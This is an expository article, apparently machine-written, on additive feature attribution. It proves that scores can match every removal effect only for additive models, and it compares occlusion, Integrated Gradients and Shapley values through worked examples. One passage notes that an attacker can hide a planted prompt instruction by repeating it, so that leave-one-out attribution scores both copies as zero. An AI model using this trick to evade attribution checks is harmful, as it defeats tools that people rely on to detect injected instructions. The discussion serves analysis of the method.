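# Why additive attributions cannot match every removal effect, and what each way of choosing scores gives up

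## Removal effects, additive scores and when they can agree

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score, meant to express how much that part contributed. The parts may be pixels in an image, entries in a patient's record or passages that a language model reads before answering a question. The same arithmetic applies to parts of the model itself, such as its neurons. Many methods are additive, meaning that the score of a group of parts is the sum of their separate scores. A reader who sees scores of 3 and 4 on two passages will assume that together they are worth 7.

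Many attribution methods score parts by removing them and recording how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 such methods, including several of the most widely used, and showed that three choices specify each one: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure (such as a predicted probability or the error on a known answer), and how to summarise the measurements for a reader. Some summary is necessary because even 20 parts have more than a million subsets. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, proved that removal-based attributions amount to rules for scoring players in a cooperative game, where the parts are the players. Much of the relevant mathematics therefore comes from game theory, even for methods whose inventors did not have a game in mind.

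Can one number per part reproduce the effect of every possible removal? Usually not, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Removal as a set function

N is the set of all parts, and n is the number of parts. Most models need a complete input, so a removed part has to be replaced with a baseline, such as a zero, an average, a grey patch or a blank. For every subset S of the parts, v(S) is the model's output when the parts in S are real and the rest are replaced with baseline values, minus its output when all parts are replaced. This v is a set function, a rule that assigns a number to every subset, and the subtraction makes v of the empty set 0.

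The removal effect of S is the drop in output when all the parts in S go missing together and the rest stay:

r(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

For a single part this is the leave-one-out score. An additive attribution is a list of n numbers, one per part, and a(S) will stand for the sum of the numbers of the parts in S. The obvious thing to want from such a list is that

a(S) = r(S) for every subset S.

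We call this the all-subsets condition. When S is a single part, it requires that part's score to equal its leave-one-out score. When S is the whole of N, it requires all the scores to sum to v(N), which is called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. The Sensitivity-n tests, introduced in 2018, check the equality for sets of one chosen size. Anyone who adds up scores to estimate the effect of a joint removal relies on all of these requirements.

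### Two features are enough for a conflict

A model that computes the logical AND of two features outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If both are present, removing either one or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each of the three removal effects is 1. Scores that match the two single removals add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both features.

Now suppose the model outputs 1 when at least one of the two features is present (logical OR). Removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Scores that match the individual removals are both 0, so a user who trusted their sum would conclude that both features could be removed without effect. Giving each feature a score of 1/2 would match the effect of removing both features, for AND as well as OR, but would be wrong whenever only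 one feature is removed.

OR is the pure case of redundancy, since either feature alone gives the same result as both. In AND, the pure case of synergy, neither feature has any effect without the other. These roles swap when we move from v to the removal effects r. For OR, the values of v on the two single features and the pair are 1, 1, 1, and the values of r are 0, 0, 1. For AND, the two lists are exchanged. Similarly, two copies of a fact are redundant as evidence but synergistic as targets for deletion, because deleting only one has no effect.

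Optimisation theory has names for these patterns, which *PhaseWin* (2026), a paper on finding the image regions behind a prediction, uses for attribution. A set function is submodular if a part never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it, supermodular if it never adds less, and modular if it always adds the same amount. Replacing v with r turns submodular functions into supermodular ones and vice versa. *PhaseWin* applies this result to search methods that score a set of regions on both how well it suffices alone and how necessary it is. If that score is the sum v(S) + r(S), swapping v and r leaves it unchanged, so it can be submodular only if it is also supermodular, and hence modular. The usual guarantee for greedy search on submodular functions therefore does not cover it.

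### The condition holds exactly when v is additive

A set function v is additive when, for every set S, v(S) equals the sum of v({i}) over the members i of S. Numbers that satisfy the all-subsets condition exist if and only if v is additive.

Suppose first that some list of numbers satisfies the condition. The equations for single removals determine every number, so none can be adjusted to fit larger sets. For any set S, the condition requires the numbers of the parts outside S to sum to v(N) − v(S). It also requires all the numbers to sum to v(N). Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the numbers of the parts inside S sum to v(S). This holds for every S, including single parts, so each part's number is the value of that part on its own, and v is additive.

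Conversely, suppose v is additive, and let each part's score be its value alone under v. Removing S then subtracts exactly its members' scores from the total, so r(S) = a(S).

The proof also shows that, when the condition holds, a part's score equals both its value alone and the drop in v when it is removed from the full set. If these two quantities differ for any part, as they do for OR (1 and 0) and AND (0 and 1), v is not additive. With three or more parts, their being equal does not prove additivity, because effects at intermediate sizes can cancel. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017) give the full criterion in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*. They prove that a game is additive, or "inessential" in their terminology, exactly when each player's marginal contribution (the change in v when that player joins a set of others) is the same for every set it joins.

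The condition therefore requires that each part's effect not depend on which other parts are present. It concerns how the model responds and has no simple link to correlation in the data. With a baseline of zero, for example, a linear model is additive however strongly its inputs correlate.

The all-subsets condition is a system of 2^n − 1 equations, one for each non-empty subset, in n unknowns. With 3 parts there are 7 equations, with 10 there are 1,023, and with 20 there are 1,048,575. Having more equations than unknowns does not prove that the system has no solution, because some equations can follow from others, as they do when v is additive. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) describes the geometry, which is more informative. The set functions that are zero on the empty set form a space of 2^n − 1 dimensions, because they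 can take any value on each non-empty subset. The additive functions form an n-dimensional subspace, because their values on the n single parts determine all the others.

With two features, every set function is a point in three-dimensional space with coordinates v(1), v(2) and v(12). The additive functions form the plane where v(12) = v(1) + v(2), and AND and OR lie on opposite sides of it. With ten features, the additive functions fill only 10 of 1,023 dimensions, so a set function with values drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being additive. Trained models are not random draws, and finding out how far a particular one is from additive takes experiment.

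### What stands in the way: interaction terms

The distance between v and an additive function can be itemised. For each set S, define

m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of parts in S. For a single part this is just its value alone. For two parts it is v(12) − v(1) − v(2), the amount by which the pair exceeds the sum of its members. For three parts one takes v of the triple, subtracts v of the three pairs and adds back v of the three single parts. At every size, m(S) is the share of v(S) that no smaller subset accounts for. These are the interaction terms; *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives them under their two older names, Möbius coefficients and Harsanyi dividends, together with the formula that runs the other way:

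v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, read each term as an AND pattern that switches on when all its members are present. In their example, a classifier recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak. Masking any one of these removes the contribution of the three-part pattern, but a separate pattern for eyes and beak can survive the loss of the forehead. Adding up the contributions of the patterns that are switched on reproduces the model's output on all 2^n masked versions of the input.

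The previous result is equivalent to saying that the all-subsets condition can be met if and only if every interaction term of two or more parts is zero. There are 2^n − n − 1 such terms, which is the difference in dimension between the full space and the additive subspace.

Interaction terms also explain the error in a sum of scores. Removing S switches off every term that has at least one member in S, and r(S) includes each of those terms once. The sum of the leave-one-out scores includes each term once for every member it has in S. For two parts i and j, the sum minus the joint effect therefore equals the total of all terms that contain both i and j. The sum is too high when that total is positive, as with AND, and too low when it is negative, as with OR.

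A single non-zero term for a pair of players is enough to break the condition. Gevaert and Saeys give an example in which three players are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone, the pairs are worth 3 (players 1 and 2), 5 (players 1 and 3) and 7 (players 2 and 3), and all three together are worth 8. The only non-zero term involving more than one player is that of players 2 and 3, which equals 1. The leave-one-out scores are 1, 3 and 5. They correctly predict the effect of removing players 1 and 2 (4) and players 1 and 3 (6). But they overestimate the effect of removing players 2 and 3, giving 8 instead of 7, and of removing all three, giving 9 instead of 8.

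### Three passages

A slightly richer example is useful for comparing methods. A language model is asked for a company's revenue in euros and given three retrieved passages, A, B and C. A and B both state the revenue in dollars, and C gives the exchange rate, so C helps only if A or B is also present. Let v measure, in arbitrary units, how strongly the model favours the right answer.

| Parts in S | v(S) | Removal effect r(S) | Interaction term m(S) | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
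|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A, B | 6 | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| A, C | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B, C | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A, B, C | 18 | 18 | −12 | 12 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the revenue. Removing both loses all 18, since the exchange rate by itself is worth 0. The interaction term of −6 for A and B cancels the double counting of a fact that appears twice. The two terms of 12 are what the exchange rate adds when either copy is present, and the −12 for all three keeps that benefit from being counted twice.

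Leave-one-out scores satisfy five of the seven equations, and no other choice of three numbers satisfies more. They fail for A and B together, where the scores sum to 0 but the removal effect is 18, and for the whole set, where they sum to 12 but the effect is 18. The scores of A and C add up correctly even though the interaction term between them is 12. With B present, the three-way term of −12 cancels it, so testing only that pair would reveal no interaction.

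The example builds on the glove game from game theory, which Stern and Tettenhorst work through. One player owns a left-hand glove, two players own a right-hand glove each, and only a matching pair has value. Passage C corresponds to the left-hand glove, and A and B to the right-hand ones. The example is 12 times the glove game plus 6 times an OR between A and B, so it contains both synergy and redundancy.

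Real retrieval has the same mixture, and *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI-generated search answers, starts from the observation that retrieved sources partly complement and partly duplicate one another. *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) explains that a predictor that adds up a learned score for each piece of evidence counts two pieces twice when they express the same dependency, because a sum has no natural way to level off. The same double counting occurs in the example if each passage is scored by what it achieves alone, since A and B would then total 12 although they contribute only 6 together. Redundancy therefore makes a sum too high or too low, depending on how the individual scores are obtained.

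Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often pairs like passages A and B occur in questions about long illustrated documents, where benchmarks usually record one correct location for each fact. One question concerns the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92 percent, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34, but the benchmark lists only the first chart. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the usable questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the listed location. Human reviewers checked part of the labelling, and most of the errors they found were missed copies, so the true share is probably higher.

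They then covered the evidence with grey boxes and asked four models again, using questions whose input contained a copy of the evidence. Of the answers that were right with nothing covered, 76 to 94% stayed right when only the listed location was covered, and 20 to 53% stayed right when every known copy was covered. Between 41 and 56% of these answers stayed right without the listed location but became wrong without any of the known copies. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, those cases have the same removal effects as OR, which are 0 for removing one copy and 1 for removing all of them. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and the questions were selected. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10% of answers, so the amount of hidden text alone is unlikely to explain the result.

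Yuan and colleagues also separate three things that a removal test might seem to establish. Covering one region tests whether that region is necessary, and covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact, but neither test can identify which copy the model used. In the three-passage example, the table would be the same whether the model always reads A or always reads B when it has both.

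### Removing and inserting

One can also build the input up from the baseline and require a(S) = v(S) for every S. The proof above shows that scores matching all removals exactly also match all insertions exactly, and the same subtraction proves the converse, so the two exact requirements are equivalent.

When scores match the effects only approximately, their insertion and deletion errors can differ. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines both errors for each set, as the gaps between the set's score and the effect of inserting or deleting it. In the three-passage example, each list of scores does better on the kind of effect it was built to match. The leave-one-out scores (0, 0, 12) have a total deletion error of 24 over the seven sets and a total insertion error of 48. Scoring each passage by its value alone (6, 6, 0) gives 48 for deletion and 36 for insertion.

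Completeness removes part of the difference between deletion and insertion. If the scores sum to v(N), the error from inserting S is the same size as the error from removing everything outside S. With scores of 3, 3 and 12, for instance, the errors total 24 for both deletion and insertion. But the largest deletion error comes from removing A and B together, and the largest insertion error comes from inserting C alone. An evaluation that removes only a few parts at a time can therefore still favour different scores from one that inserts only a few.

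### The baseline changes v itself

All of this takes v as given, but v depends on what replaces a missing part. Covert and colleagues list the options in use: zeros, default values such as grey pixels, blurring, samples from a generative model, and averages over the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of v is often the most consequential modelling choice in methods that use the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff.

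The baseline matters even when the removal effects don't conflict. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, analysed the deletion metric, which ranks attribution methods by how fast the output falls as their highest-scored pixels are removed. For a linear model with zeros as the baseline, they proved that methods that multiply each weight by its pixel's value rank best. When the baseline is instead the pixel plus random noise, methods that use the weight alone rank best. The model is additive in both cases, but changing the baseline changes the quantity that the scores are supposed to match.

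The choice of baseline can also create a conflict. Suppose a model adds two columns of a table that always hold the same value x and average zero over the data. If zeros replace missing entries, v is x for either column alone and 2x for both, which is additive. If a missing column instead takes its expected value given the remaining column, v is 2x whether one column or both are present, because the remaining column determines the missing one. This is OR. Sarpong and Commey note that such conditional averages agree with plain replacement only when the features are independent.

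Ren and colleagues give an example in which the conflict appears with both sets of baselines, but its size differs. The model is w(p − 2)(q − 3), and the input is p = 3, q = 4. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, removing either feature sets the product to zero, and the only interaction term is w for the pair, which acts as an AND. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same model has terms of −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, plus 2w for the empty input, which the shift to v(∅) = 0 subtracts. The single removal effects are then 2w and 3w, while the joint effect is −w, so for positive w removing both features raises the output. In general, the pair's term in this model is w times (p minus its baseline) times (q minus its baseline). It vanishes only if some feature's baseline equals its actual value, in which case "removing" that feature does nothing.

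Better baselines are still worth looking for. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations (2026)* describes how replacing missing parts with fixed values produces inputs unlike those the model saw in training, which skews its predictions, so some of the measured effect comes from the replacement values. Ren and colleagues measured how much interaction strength various baselines left behind or newly created, relative to the original (lower is better). Zeros did much worse than averages on handwritten digits (1.17 against 0.30) and slightly better on small colour photographs (0.66 against 0.80). Baselines they learned for this purpose scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

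A cleaner baseline makes v more trustworthy but does not make it additive. For example, deleting passage A from a prompt needs hardly any filler, and the model can still read the revenue in passage B.

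## Pixel occlusion and Integrated Gradients in the Sensitivity-n tests

When v is not additive, every list of scores gets some removal effects wrong, and methods differ in which ones. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) used this fact to build a test for neural networks in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the features' scores sum to the drop in output from removing the whole set. If |N| is the total number of features, Sensitivity-|N| is completeness, and the all-subsets condition is Sensitivity-n for every n from 1 to |N|.

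Two of the methods they tested sit at opposite ends of this range. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-|N|.

### Occlusion gets single removals right

In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch over images and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. Ancona and colleagues used a finer version, Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in output. That drop is the leave-one-out score, so Sensitivity-1 always holds, but the scores for a larger set of features need not add up to the drop from removing them together. The method is also slow, because a 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,176 runs of the model, one for each pixel.

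In an example from the same paper, the scores concentrate on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches are large. This may be because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle. It remains recognisable without any one pixel but much less so without a wheel, so the importance of the wheel is not the sum of the importances of its pixels.

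In the three-passage example, the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 12 miss the joint effect of removing A and B. They also depend heavily on what else the search retrieved. With only A and C in the prompt, removing A loses all 18 units, so A scores 18. Adding the duplicate B reduces A's score to 0.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each passage in a prompt by how much information it carries about the model's next word beyond what the rest of the prompt supplies. This is similar to leave-one-out, and in theory exact duplicates each score zero. They want this because repetition should not look like independent confirmation, and because an attacker should not be able to make a planted instruction look important by repeating it. However, an attacker can also hide an instruction by planting it twice, since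 each copy is then redundant given the other and both score zero, even if together they determine the answer.

Sengupta and colleagues describe two people who give the same directions to a café, and want the first to get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula treats exact duplicates alike, so neither person gets any. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the existing passages unchanged. This is false when the new passage copies an old one, because by their own result on duplicates the old passage's score then falls to zero.

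Leave-one-out works much better when each fact appears only once. In the experiments with covered document regions, Yuan and colleagues included control questions whose key fact appeared in a single place. Only 11 to 33% of the right answers stayed right after that place was covered, far fewer than when the document held another copy. A single removal is therefore informative about a fact that is known to have no duplicates. They also searched for duplicates automatically. In tests on three models, covering all the copies found closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every annotated copy.

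### Integrated Gradients gets the total right

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, needs a model f whose output has a slope with respect to each feature. For an input x and a baseline x̄, the score of feature i is

IG(i) = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

All the features move together in a straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the input (t = 1). The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i.

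Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the rate at which f changes with t is the sum of every feature's slope times its distance. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x̄), which is v(N). Software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points, so the attributions add up to v(N) only approximately.

Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion has a formula similar to that of Integrated Gradients. Both scores are a distance times an average slope, but occlusion moves only feature i and keeps the others at their real values, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together. When passage B is fully present, adding passage A has no effect, so occlusion gives A a score of zero. Integrated Gradients also measures the effect of A when B is mostly absent, and in that range A does have an effect.

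Integrated Gradients requires running the model on a passage that is partly present. No such text exists, but a program can scale down the vectors that represent the words. The model's behaviour on these intermediate inputs affects the scores, even though removal experiments don't test it.

The following calculation on the three-passage example shows how much this can matter. It is not a published result. Let a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, be the degrees to which A, B and C are present. The values of v in the example equal (6 + 12c) times the OR of a and b. OR is defined only for 0 and 1, and it can be extended to the values in between in more than one way.

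One choice is a + b − ab. On the line where a = b = c = t, the slope with respect to a is (6 + 12t)(1 − t), which averages 5. The slope with respect to c is 12(2t − t²), which averages 8. The scores are therefore 5, 5 and 8.

Another choice is min(1, a + b), which reaches its maximum as soon as both passages are half present. The slope with respect to a is 6 + 12t up to t = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 4.5. The slope with respect to c averages 9, which makes the scores 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Both versions of the model have the same seven removal effects.

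| Parts removed | True effect | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 12) | IG, a + b − ab (5, 5, 8) | IG, min(1, a + b) (4.5, 4.5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| A, B | 18 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| A, C | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13.5 |
| B, C | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13.5 |
| A, B, C | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

The absolute errors add up to 24 in each of the three columns of predictions. Leave-one-out's errors fall on two sets, and its error for A and B is 18. Integrated Gradients has errors on six sets, and the largest is 8 or 9.

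A more contrived model gives A and B different Integrated Gradients scores even though they are interchangeable in every removal experiment. It adds the term sin(10π(a − b))/(2π) to the first version. The term never exceeds 0.16 in size, and it is zero whenever every passage is either fully present or fully absent, so all the removal effects stay the same. But at a = b its slope is 5 with respect to a and −5 with respect to b, so the Integrated Gradients scores become 10 for A, 0 for B and 8 for the third passage.

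Murphy and Shrestha (2026) found a related effect with functions of two variables in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. They explained the output at a fixed point while moving a small, distant bump in the function around a circle. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. In an image classifier, they found that the method accumulated most of its attribution early on the line, while the input was still far from the actual image. Sarpong and Commey therefore list the path, along with the baseline and the definition of v, among the choices researchers should report with their scores.

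### When the methods agree

Proposition 4 of Ancona and colleagues covers occlusion, Integrated Gradients and three other methods: Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the output's slope at the actual input, and DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, which pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. They proved that these five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task in question, in which case all five give the same scores. Their intuitive explanation is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

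The proof defines a linear model as a weighted sum of the features plus constants, which is stricter than the additivity that the all-subsets condition needs. For example, the model x₁² + x₂² is additive but not linear. With a baseline of zero, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give scores of x₁² and x₂², which match every removal effect, while Gradient × Input gives twice those values. Additivity is therefore enough for occlusion and Integrated Gradients to satisfy Sensitivity-n for every subset size, but Gradient × Input needs linear behaviour.

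For a nonlinear model, the proof uses two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Every non-additive model has such a pair on some input, but on a particular input the first mismatch may appear only in a larger set. Suppose three passages state the same fact and any one of them is enough. Leave-one-out scores of zero are then correct for removing any one or two passages but wrong for removing all three, so testing every pair would not reveal the problem.

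In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) extended the agreement on linear models to any method that is complete for a fixed baseline, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and scores a weighted sum of models with the same weighted sum of their scores. On a linear model, every such method multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. On a smooth nonlinear model, the scores also include a remainder, and the paper's bound on it grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. Methods that meet these requirements can therefore disagree where interactions are strong.

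### What the Sensitivity-n tests found

Ancona and colleagues first tested an image of a zero on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty background in the middle of the zero, and occlusion did not. They then removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest scores. The occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that no single background pixel matters much, but changing many of them makes the image look less like a zero. The choice of baseline contributes to this, because they had scaled the images so that background was −1 and ink was 1, and "removing" a background pixel by setting it to zero turned it grey.

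To test this, they drew 100 random sets of features for each of several sizes, from one feature up to about 80% of them. For each size, they computed the correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the actual change in output, then averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks included two types of digit classifier (MNIST), each with four kinds of unit, a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the larger Inception V3 network for photographs, and two networks that judge whether IMDB film reviews are positive.

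Occlusion's correlation was necessarily perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though on the simple networks it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. The paper recommends occlusion for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing the effects of many features together. DeepLIFT was usually a good, faster approximation to Integrated Gradients, but not in a network that multiplies internal signals, where it can lose completeness. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

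On one of the film-review networks, which was very shallow, all the methods agreed, with nearly perfect correlation at almost every size. Each word contributed about the same amount whatever the other words were. This network classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly, the same as the other review network, which reads words in sequence and can combine them in more complex ways. A trained network can therefore come close to satisfying the all-subsets condition, at least on a task where counting positive and negative words works well.

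A high correlation does not show that sums of scores equal the removal effects, because correlation ignores the scale of the scores and any constant error. In the three-passage example, the scores 5, 5 and 8 correlate perfectly with the single removal effects 0, 0 and 12, although all three scores are wrong. For pairs, leave-one-out predicts 0, 12 and 12, and the true effects are 18, 12 and 12. Two of the three predictions are exact, but the correlation is −1. Tests with 100 sets give less extreme results, but they still measure only whether the sums rise and fall with the effects. They also cannot check completeness directly, because there is only one set of size |N| and a correlation needs at least two.

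### Newer models

Murphy and Shrestha repeated the test on 1,000 photographs with two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Integrated Gradients had an average correlation of 0.02 on both. Their own method, Reveal-IG, did best of the eight they compared, with a correlation of 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance. They did not test occlusion.

These numbers do not show how much of the failure comes from interactions, because removing scattered pixels also produces strange images. Srinivas and Fleuret found that, for another image classifier, blacking out the pixels that several methods ranked highest changed the output about as much as blacking out random ones. They attributed this to the artefacts that scattered black pixels create. Scores could therefore be uninformative about such removals and still describe the effect of removing whole objects reasonably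 well.

Reveal-IG replaces the line of single images with a sequence of noise distributions that gradually narrow around the actual image, and it integrates the model's average output over each distribution. The sequence stops while some noise remains, so the scores sum to the change in the average output for noisy images, and completeness does not hold exactly for the clean image. On ResNet-50, loosening completeness in this way went together with better predictions for random subsets. The correlation was 0.080 when moderate noise remained at the end and 0.035 when almost none did.

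*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with single removals inside two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged ethical dilemmas, sometimes with a hint in the prompt that the author was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small additional network to edit the model's internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word), so that the model would respond to one version of the prompt as it would to the other. The parts here are the edits, and v measures how much closer they bring the model's word predictions to the target. Zero is a natural baseline because a zero edit leaves the model's state unchanged.

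For each text, they took the five edits with the largest Integrated Gradients scores and five random ones, and removed each in turn while keeping all the other edits. The median rank correlation between scores and removal effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Edit size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores carried information beyond edit size. A high correlation is easier to get with this mix of top and random edits than among edits of similar importance. The experiment also tested only single removals, so it doesn't show how well sums of scores predict the effect of removing several edits together.

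### A conflict that does not need interactions

Gradients raise a further problem because importance can mean two things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate both with two investments whose combined value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment earns far more, so the second matters more for deciding what to do next. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final value and the second for $10,000. The weights 1.05 and 10 are a local attribution, and the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 are a global one.

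Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, one score per feature cannot meet both a basic local requirement and a basic global one. Their result covers piecewise-linear models, including networks of ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). Such a model divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, with fixed weights w and constant b. The local requirement, weak dependence on the input, is that all inputs in the same region get the same scores, determined only by that region's w and b. The global requirement is completeness in a broader sense than before, namely that some rule, such as adding up the scores, must recover the output from the scores and the input.

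The proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores. With D features, a model has D weights and one constant in a region, but only D scores. Some pair of models with different weights or constants in the region must therefore have the same scores. No rule can recover the output from the scores and the input, because it would give both models the same output throughout the region, which is impossible when their weights or constants differ. The proof assumes that scores vary continuously with the model's parameters, since otherwise a contrived method could pack two numbers into the digits of one.

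Measuring the output relative to a baseline does not generally help. If the baseline lies in another region, its scores provide another D numbers, but the rule now requires 2D + 1 numbers, consisting of both sets of weights and the difference between the two constants. The conflict disappears if the network has no constant terms, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region. Otherwise it can occur even with a single feature, and so without any interaction between features.

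Integrated Gradients is complete, so it has to violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) all lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), their Integrated Gradients scores are (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6), so the ranking of the two features reverses as the input moves away from the baseline. Occlusion gives both features a score equal to the whole output at each of these points, because setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0.

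Their remedy is to score the constants as well. Networks contain a constant, or bias term, in many of their units, and for a ReLU network

f(x) = the sum of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i over all features + the sum of b_k · ∂f/∂b_k over all bias terms

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor, so the output equals the sum of each feature times its slope. A bias term acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the equality still holds in a network with biases if the sum includes their contributions. The feature slopes and bias contributions together satisfy both requirements, but they are no longer one number per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single image for display and note that this image again cannot satisfy both requirements.

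The identity also fails to solve the problem of joint removals. The OR of two features can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which has two bias terms, both equal to 1. When a and b are both 1, the ReLU unit is off and the output has zero slope with respect to either feature. The remedy therefore gives the outer bias term a score of 1 and everything else 0. The scores sum exactly to the output, but a reader cannot tell from them that removing both features would reduce the output to zero.

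## Shapley values and the information they lose

Occlusion measures each part's effect only when all the other parts are present. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that part is added, over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time to an empty input. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, but they require only the model's outputs on subsets of the parts, so no passage has to be partly present.

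### A value for games that are not additive

Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theorists assumed that players can put a value on every prospect, including having to play another game, so they needed a number for what a game is worth to each player. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory provided one only for additive games. Shapley designed his value to cover the rest, known as essential games, which are exactly the set functions that fail the all-subsets condition.

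Shapley inherited three assumptions from the older theory: utility is objective and transferable, players cooperate, and the set function v describes the game adequately. Features don't cooperate or receive utility, so the first two assumptions are at best metaphors in attribution. Because of the third, two models with the same v always get the same scores. In the contrived model of the previous section, passages A and B were interchangeable in every removal experiment, so their Shapley values are equal, even though Integrated Gradients gave 10 to A and 0 to B.

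The formula for part i is

φ_i = the sum, over all subsets S of the other parts, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The last factor is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three passages there are six orders, and each row below shows what each passage contributes when they are added in one of those orders.

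| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Every row sums to 18, so the averages do too.

Integrated Gradients gave the same scores for the version of the model that used a + b − ab. If each passage arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all six orders are equally likely. If A arrives at time t, each of the other passages has already arrived with probability t. When a, b and c are all set to t, this version of the model equals the average of v with each passage present with probability t. Its slope with respect to a is therefore A's average marginal contribution at time t, and Integrated Gradients averages this slope over t. The version with min(1, a + b) does not average v in this way, so its scores differed.

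### Four axioms and one answer

Shapley derived the formula from axioms. In the version that Stern and Tettenhorst use, there are four:

- Completeness: the scores sum to v(N).
- Null player: a part that never changes v gets 0.
- Symmetry: two parts that contribute equally to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two set functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.

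Shapley himself needed only three axioms, because his first combined completeness with the null-player condition. The combined axiom, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, is that if only the members of some set T ever affect v, their scores must sum to v(T).

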